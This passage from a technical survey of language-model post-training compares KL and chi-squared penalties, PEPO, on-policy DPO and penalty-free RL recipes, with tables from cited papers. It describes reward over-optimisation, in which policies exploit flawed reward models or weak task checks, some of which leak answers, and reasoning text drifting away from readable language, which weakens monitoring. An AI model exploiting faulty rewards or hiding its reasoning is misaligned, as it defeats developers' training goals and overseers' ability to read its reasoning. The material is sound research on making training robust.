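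An example from the paper shows the consequence. A prompt has four possible responses, and the dataset contains $n$ comparisons. The reference policy gives a probability of one half to a safe answer, $1/(2n)$ to each of two rare answers, and the rest to a poor answer. The safe answer has a true reward of 0.5 and the poor one 0. One rare answer has a true reward of 1 and the other 0, but the developer does not know which is which. With $n=100$, there is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, in which case the learned reward may score the worse one higher.

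Suppose it does. The next table compares the best policy under a KL penalty with the best one under the combined penalty that Huang and colleagues propose, which adds half the chi-squared divergence:

| β | KL: bad rare answer | KL: true reward | Combined: bad rare answer | Combined: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
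| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The reference has a true reward of 0.255, and always giving the safe answer would earn 0.5. A KL penalty does reasonably well at $\beta=0.2$, but at $\beta=0.1$ it makes the policy worse than the reference. The combined penalty works over a much wider range of $\beta$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to $e^{R/\beta}$, but the combined penalty allows only about $1+R/\beta$. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, those limits are about 485 million and 21.

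### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang and colleagues build the combined penalty into DPO by repeating the derivation. For a penalty of the form $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$, the reward equals $\beta f'(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for the prompt, provided the best policy leaves every response some probability. Chi-squared alone can reduce a probability to zero, so they keep the KL term as well. Apart from constants, the derivative is then

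$$\phi(z)=z+\ln z,\qquad z=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

χPO replaces $\ln z$ in the DPO loss with $\phi(z)$, a one-line code change, and also clips very large margins. In the example of policies A, B and C at $\beta=0.1$, A's loss falls to 0.28 while B's is 0.56, so their losses are no longer equal.

B and C still tie, because χPO also uses only the responses in the data. The proof assumes that implicit rewards for the same prompt never differ by more than some limit $V$, and this assumption rules out C. Policy C makes X 900,000 times as likely as it was. DPO's formula turns that increase into an implicit reward of only 1.4 points, but χPO's gives about 90,000, so any reasonable limit excludes C.

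With $\beta$ suitably chosen, the guarantee is that, for any policy $\pi'$ one might have hoped to match,

$$J(\pi')-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi')\,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration, $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The shortfall depends on the coverage of $\pi'$ alone, whereas the bounds for DPO depend on the worst-covered policy that training could have chosen. The constants are too large for the formula to predict real performance, since $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 when $R=5$. Nobody knows how to find the ideal $\beta$ from data, either.

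The experiments used Pythia 1B and the Reddit summaries, with GPT-4o comparing each policy's summaries with those in the dataset:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, in the first row, the two methods are level within the margin of error. χPO is more robust to a bad choice of $\beta$ or too much training, although its win rate also dropped after four passes at $\beta=0.05$. The comparison somewhat favours χPO, because DPO had no equivalent of the two extra parameters that Huang and colleagues tuned. They had used a more general version of $\phi$ for stability, and one of its parameters could replace the ratio with its fourth root.

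Huang and colleagues also object to the SFT term as a cure for over-optimisation. Earlier work had justified the term as a form of pessimism, which means choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable reward consistent with the data. That proof needs the set of possible rewards to be convex, meaning that a blend of any two is also in the set, and neural networks do not satisfy this condition. In the example with two rare answers, the two candidate policies are mirror images and the reference gives both rare answers the same probability, so the SFT term is equal for both policies and cannot favour the right one. This worst case is compatible with the term's success in the refusal experiment, where the problem was that preferred responses in the data had lost probability.

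*SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to comparisons with corrupted labels or labels that must stay private.

### When another model wrote the responses

Both guarantees assume that developers know roughly which distribution the responses came from. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) note in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that this assumption often fails. UltraFeedback, for instance, contains responses from GPT-4 and other models whose probabilities outsiders cannot obtain. As a partial fix for such cases, Rafailov and colleagues had suggested training the reference on the preferred responses first.

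Barla and colleagues' method, PEPO, avoids the problem by measuring disagreement between policies. It splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each, using small sets of added weights to limit compute. Apart from a correction for each prompt, the combined policy gives every response the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. If one policy overrates an unjudged response at 0.30 and another gives it 0.01, the combined policy uses 0.01 before rescaling. This resembles the pessimistic reference described earlier, which relied on a person's help instead of rescaling.

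Generating a response takes longer when the members disagree, because more attempts are rejected. The exact procedure samples a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the combined value divided by that member's own value. PEPO improved on DPO with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and also worked well with Yi-34B. However, the proof covers only a finite table of prompts and responses with a separate entry for each, so it does not account for how a network generalises.

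### What fresh comparisons change

A policy can also generate new responses for people or a judge to compare. As with repeated best-of-n fine-tuning, each round makes good answers more common in the next batch, so the next comparisons are more informative.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for a simplified class of policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features. On-policy DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ to get within $\epsilon$ of the best KL-penalised policy. In the worst case, any method limited to pairs from the starting policy needs a number proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. For $\epsilon=0.01$, those factors are 4.6 and 10,000. Both are multiplied by a coverage coefficient, so the first batch must still be large when the starting policy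 rarely gives good answers.

Their experiments agree in direction. On-policy DPO did better than DPO on a fixed dataset, as it had in He and colleagues' tests, and it kept improving from round to round. The theorem assumes that labels follow the true preferences, and Kim and colleagues warn that repeatedly training on one AI judge's labels can lead to overfitting or degenerate output.

Fresh responses can help even without new labels. Raheja and Pochhi describe HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on a fixed dataset and adds an explicit form of the KL penalty that DPO only implies, computed on samples from the current policy. In the earlier example, this would distinguish B from C, because a sampler would draw X nine times in ten and the estimated divergence would be about 12 nats. However, Huang and colleagues' example shows that such a penalty can be too weak.

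On-policy sampling does not prevent likelihood displacement either. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the models being trained generated the refusal pairs, and displacement occurred because the two responses in each pair were too alike. A policy that already behaves well will produce many such pairs, so developers who collect fresh comparisons still need to choose which ones to train on.

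## Training without a KL penalty to a reference

Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so training maximises the reward alone. In the earlier four-response example, the policy then learns to give the worst answer every time, yet several leading models were trained this way. Most training without the penalty uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, programming and operating a computer.

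### Which recipes have no penalty

Training without a KL penalty was already common in 2025. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites four 2025 papers that set $\beta$ to zero. Two of them are DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and GTA1, which trains models to locate items on a screen.

*GLM-5* (2026) is the technical report on a 744-billion-parameter model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. For the stage that trains reasoning, the team removed the KL term from an existing algorithm "to accelerate RL improvement". Judge models or evaluation systems gave each answer a yes-or-no reward. The formula still contains a $\beta$ of 2, but this $\beta$ limits a numerical mismatch described below. The team's statement about removing the KL term applies to the reasoning stage, not to a later stage that uses learned rewards to improve qualities such as empathy and writing style.

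Lambert's lecture states that the recipes for Moonshot's Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the training of K1.5 and K2 as policy mirror descent, which solves a series of KL-penalised problems. The two accounts are compatible because mirror descent measures each penalty from the latest policy. The changes add up over successive steps, as they do when the reference is reset, so the penalties do not keep the policy near its starting point.

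The third recipe Lambert names is for *terminal agents*, models that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models on 13,565 such tasks, using programs to check the results. Their 9-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Lambert, a co-author, reports that the team tried a small KL penalty, which made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The final recipe therefore omits the penalty ($\beta=0$).

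A policy trained without a KL penalty does not necessarily drift far from its starting model. Lambert shows a GRPO run on OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, with $\beta=0$ and checkable rewards. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the KL divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated.

### Why developers drop it

Lambert's main argument is that checkable rewards are much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. A reward model has to extrapolate when it scores text unlike its training data, whereas a correct test of a program gives the right result for any program. If the checks are right, no bad answer can get a high score, as D does in the four-response example.

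However, real checks are often wrong. Ivison and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to audit their tasks, and it flagged 76.4% as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% as leaking the answer. GLM-5's judge models can also make mistakes. So "verifiable" describes how a reward is computed and does not guarantee that the reward is correct.

Another argument for dropping the penalty is that it can slow training when responses are long. A small penalty barely limits the final pass rate on most tasks, because for a yes-or-no reward the best penalised policy can multiply the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. But a drift of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 2,500 nats over 50,000 tokens. At $\beta=0.001$ the penalty is then 2.5 points, while passing is worth only one, and much of that drift may have nothing to do with passing. Averaging the penalty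 over tokens avoids this problem but limits only the drift per token, and behaviour can change a lot while that average stays small.

A KL penalty also requires running a frozen copy of the model on every response. According to Yang and colleagues, many recipes omit the penalty because training is more efficient without it.

### A mismatch that the reference penalty does not measure

According to Lambert, the pressing problem in long tool-using runs is drift from the policy that generated the data, rather than from the starting policy. This drift occurs partly because one program generates responses quickly and another computes the updates, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. In asynchronous training, the weights also change while responses are still being generated.

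Small errors accumulate over a long response. If each token's probability is off by 1% in a random direction, the probability of a 10,000-token response is typically off by a factor of about $e$ (2.7), because the error in the log-probability grows with the square root of the length. Lambert reports that the TMax runs were stable below 5 assistant turns and became less stable beyond 10.

A KL penalty measured from the starting policy does not correct this. The policy could be identical to the reference and still receive bad updates. Developers therefore discard tokens on which the two programs disagree too much. The *GLM-5* team divided the training program's probability by the sampling program's, and kept only tokens with a ratio between 1/2 and 2. Ivison and colleagues used a method called DPPO, which looks at the absolute difference instead. The two rules can disagree:

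| Token | Probability when sampled | Probability in training | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 2.5 | 0.0015 |
| Common | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

GLM-5's rule discards the rare token and keeps the common one. A limit of 0.1 on the difference would do the opposite. Lambert notes that ratios become extreme for unlikely tokens, while the divergence that DPPO estimates stays stable.

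Both teams also reduced the mismatch at its source. GLM-5's attention mechanism selects which earlier tokens to read. When this selection could give different results on identical inputs, performance fell drastically within a few training steps. A slightly slower, deterministic version fixed this. Ivison and colleagues computed the network's last layer at higher precision, used larger groups of responses and made their test machines more reliable. Their runs had often collapsed after 300 steps, and more reliable machines could be enough for training to run smoothly to 1,000.

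### Why training may stay near its start anyway

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that reinforcement learning is biased toward policies close to the original. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of models with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs used a yes-or-no reward and no KL penalty. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks to see what they had forgotten.

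The GRPO models forgot less than SFT models that reached the same accuracy on the new task. Their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as they learned, while the SFT models' scores fell a lot. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss on other tasks.

To find out why, the researchers built a small problem that they could train to completion. A three-layer network first learned to classify images of digits and clothing. It then trained only on saying whether a digit was odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Many different policies were therefore perfect. The team measured how much the network had forgotten about clothing and fitted a quadratic curve to various measures of change:

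| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\Vert\,\pi)$, on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_0)$, on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Changes in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Changes in internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Here $\pi_0$ is the policy before fine-tuning. The fit of 0.96 that Lambert's lecture quotes comes from this toy problem, and the fit for the language models was 0.71. The relationship is still useful because developers can measure the divergence on the new task without knowing which old skills to test.

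A further experiment separated two differences between GRPO and SFT. GRPO trains on the model's own current answers, and it also pushes incorrect answers down. Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry task with all four combinations:

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy | 1–0 Reinforce: less forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |
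| Elsewhere | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

How each method behaved depended on where its training answers came from. 1–0 Reinforce, which is just SFT on the model's own correct answers, behaved like GRPO. SimPO, a relative of DPO, behaved like SFT even though it lowered the probability of incorrect answers. These results contradict an explanation by Lai and colleagues, who had attributed the difference to negative examples.

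SFT can also cause little forgetting if its data are close to what the model already does. In the digit problem, the team calculated the perfectly accurate labelling with the smallest KL divergence from the original network. The network trained on those labels with SFT forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

### How far the theory goes

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with pass-or-fail rewards, policy-gradient training converges to the policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy among those whose answers always pass. If the policy can represent any distribution, that policy is Dymetman's filtered model, which removes failing answers and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions.

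The argument treats training as alternating between two steps, reweighting the policy's answers towards those that pass and fitting the policy to the result. Ordinary gradient steps can behave differently. Suppose responses A and B pass and C fails, and a softmax policy starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The gradient on each passing logit is the response's probability times the current failure rate, so the more common correct answer gets the larger push. Following this gradient in very small steps gives:

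| Stage | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 2 |
| Later | 0.663 | 0.166 | 0.172 | 4 |
| Later still | 0.858 | 0.107 | 0.035 | 8 |
| Filtered model | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 2 |

In the third row, the reverse KL from the starting policy is 1.15 nats, and the lowest possible value at that pass rate is 1.02. The policy has stayed fairly close to the start in KL but has lost much of its variety. Training without a penalty can therefore cause little forgetting and still make the policy converge on one way of answering.

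The theorem also concerns reverse KL, whereas forward KL predicted forgetting slightly better. The filtered model gives failing answers zero probability, so its forward KL from the starting model is infinite. The theorem supports the idea that on-policy training is conservative, but it does not explain how well forward KL predicted forgetting.

Shenfeld and colleagues worked with models of moderate size and did not study training on samples from an older policy, which is how asynchronous recipes such as TMax train. Forgetting can still matter in a large recipe with several stages. GLM-5's developers found that training on one objective after another could erode earlier skills, so they added a final stage in which the model learns from its own earlier checkpoints.

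In this stage, each token's advantage is

$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi(y_t)}$$

where the teacher is a checkpoint that was good at the kind of prompt in question. On samples from the current policy, this is minus the $k_1$ estimate of the divergence from the teacher. The update therefore lowers a token-by-token reverse KL. GLM-5's developers removed the KL term from reasoning training and later used a KL divergence as the whole objective, with better-trained policies as the reference.

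### When a missing penalty hurts

Yang and colleagues found a setting where the penalty helps. They trained agents to use phones and websites from screenshots, with a program that rewarded each action based on whether it matched one recorded demonstration. A matching action is right, but the program marks every other action as wrong, including useful alternatives such as opening a page through a menu instead of a search box.

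With and without a KL penalty, the training reward rose along almost the same curve. Without one, scores on test tasks declined later in training, and the policy's entropy fell sharply. For their 3-billion-parameter model, the results were:

| β | AndroidWorld, tasks completed | AndroidControl, one attempt | AndroidControl, best of four | Mind2Web, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.7% | 49.8% | 58.0% | 43.8% |
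| 0.001 | 25.2% | 55.8% | 65.8% | 42.7% |
| 0.01 | 21.7% | 51.5% | 64.8% | 43.4% |
| 0.05 | 20.0% | 49.8% | 66.1% | 41.4% |

AndroidWorld tests whether the agent completes whole tasks on a live device. The other three columns test single steps against recorded answers, and the two AndroidControl columns use that benchmark's high-level instructions. The penalty helps most clearly on AndroidControl, especially with four attempts, where variety helps. On Mind2Web with one attempt, no penalty was slightly better. The AndroidWorld percentages are consistent with a test of 115 tasks, so the lead of $\beta=0.001$ over no penalty is four tasks. A penalty of 0.05 did worse there than no penalty.

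The penalty also made single-step accuracy a better predictor of success on whole tasks. Across saved checkpoints, the correlation between the two was 0.89 with a penalty and 0.63 without. This matters to developers who choose a checkpoint by its single-step score because testing on live devices is slow.

Yang and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on the chance of completing a task of up to $H$ steps:

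$$J\ge 1-H\,C\,(1-M-\eta)$$

$M$ is the probability of matching the demonstration, $\eta$ is the probability of another valid action, and $C$ measures how much more often the agent reaches some situations than the demonstrators did. Over $H=10$ steps, with $C=1$, $M=0.90$ and $\eta=0.08$, the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time. If $C$ doubles, the guarantee drops to 60%, although single-step accuracy is the same. A KL penalty limits changes in $C$ and $\eta$, so $M$ becomes a better guide to success.

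The bound explains the direction of the effect but not its size. The limit on $C$ includes the term $H\sqrt{2\varepsilon}/\rho$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest KL divergence in any situation and $\rho$ is the probability of the rarest situation in the data. With $H=10$, $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\rho=0.0001$, that term is about 4,500, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything useful.

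### Reasoning that drifts away from ordinary language

A reward for the final answer does not constrain the reasoning text before it. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask how far that text can move from ordinary language, which matters to anyone who reads it to monitor a model. They define language drift as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

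where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. This is a forward KL, with human writing as the reference.

Training on answer rewards alone provably allows unlimited drift, because the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the answers as good as before. Under supervised fine-tuning, drift has a finite limit, because the loss becomes large if the model stops producing the reasoning in its training data. Both results describe how far the reasoning could drift, not how far it usually does.

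Their third theorem is that any cap on drift also caps the achievable reward, since a looser cap always allows a higher reward. They conclude that readable reasoning and the best performance are in conflict. The theorem is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the definition of drift counts answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people answer a question wrongly 10% of the time. A model that errs one time in a thousand has a drift of at least 0.37 nats, and one that errs one time in a million has at least 1.06, even if both write ordinary English. Drift grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can come entirely from the answers, but argue that a wrong human argument followed by a right answer has changed its meaning. They have not tested this theorem experimentally.

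They did test whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to follow than SFT does. They trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with five runs per method. Three other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer that the trained model would give. In the table, a negative gap means that the reasoning from reinforcement learning was less legible than the reasoning from SFT at similar accuracy:

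| Model | Accuracy before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT | Gap, outside readers | Gap, other runs as readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Accuracy before training counts a response as correct if either its first or last answer is correct, because the base models often answered the question and then invented new ones. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and they were the only models whose reasoning became less legible. Separate runs of these two models were also worse at interpreting one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after SFT, which suggests that each run had developed its own conventions.

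Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a task is new to the model. This would fit with RL's Razor, since a policy can stay close to its start only if good answers are already within reach. But three models is a small sample, and Qwen differs from the others in more than its starting accuracy. The comparison is also with SFT on written-out human solutions rather than reinforcement learning under a KL penalty, so it does not show whether a penalty would have kept the reasoning readable. As related evidence, they cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed languages in its reasoning. A penalty on the mixing made the text more readable but worsened the results.

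### Repairing the reward or the update

A KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward. Another approach is to improve the reward itself, which Ivison and colleagues tested for terminal agents. They had a language model rewrite the weak checks their audit had found, dropped the tasks it could not repair, and trained the same 9-billion-parameter model on the original tasks and, separately, on the repaired ones. The repairs raised its score from 59.8% to 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite and from 27.3% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, though the second gain is close to the margin of error.

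For learned rewards, developers can score each response with several reward models and use the lowest score, so that a response has to satisfy all of them. In the four-response example, suppose a second model gives A, B and C the same scores as the first, but gives the flawed answer D a score of 0 instead of 6. At $\beta=0.5$, the best policy's true reward rises from −3.73 to 1.59. With no KL penalty, it reaches 2. If both models overrate D, adding the second makes no difference. This is a serious limitation, since models trained on the same comparisons can easily share a flaw. In its general stage, the GLM-5 team combined fixed rules, reward models that output a score, and language models that write an evaluation. The team regards the reward models as easier to exploit and the written evaluations as noisier.

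*Distributionally robust* methods optimise over a range of plausible rewards. The simplest version maximises the worst-case reward, which can lead to very cautious choices. Suppose a safe answer scores 1 under either of two plausible rewards, while a bolder one scores 5 under the first and 0.5 under the second. Maximising the worst-case reward selects the safe answer. The Wasserstein method mentioned earlier, which corrects a learned reward for its uncertainty, is based on *regret*, the gap between a choice and the best choice under the same reward. The safe answer's largest regret is 4 and the bolder answer's is 0.5, so minimising the largest regret would select the bolder one.

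Ackermann and colleagues change the optimiser instead. In their tests of reference resets on learned rewards, the reward model was more accurate when the gradient was small, so they propose *gradient regularisation*, which penalises large gradients directly. In a simple form, training maximises

$$J(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $J$ is the average reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength. This requires no reference policy. For a softmax policy over the four responses, the gradient has length 0.37 at the reference and 1.41 when the policy is split evenly between C and D. The penalty therefore puts a barrier on the way to D. Once the policy always answers D, however, the gradient is zero and the penalty disappears, so the method depends on stopping the exploit early.

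For agents trained with partly reliable checks, Yang and colleagues weakened the updates that make sampled actions less likely. When few of the sampled actions match the demonstration, a non-matching action is more likely to be a valid alternative, so its negative update is made smaller. They kept the KL penalty alongside this rule. Success for a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 39.1% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld and from 22.2% to 24.4% on a test with websites, but the rule was sensitive to its settings.
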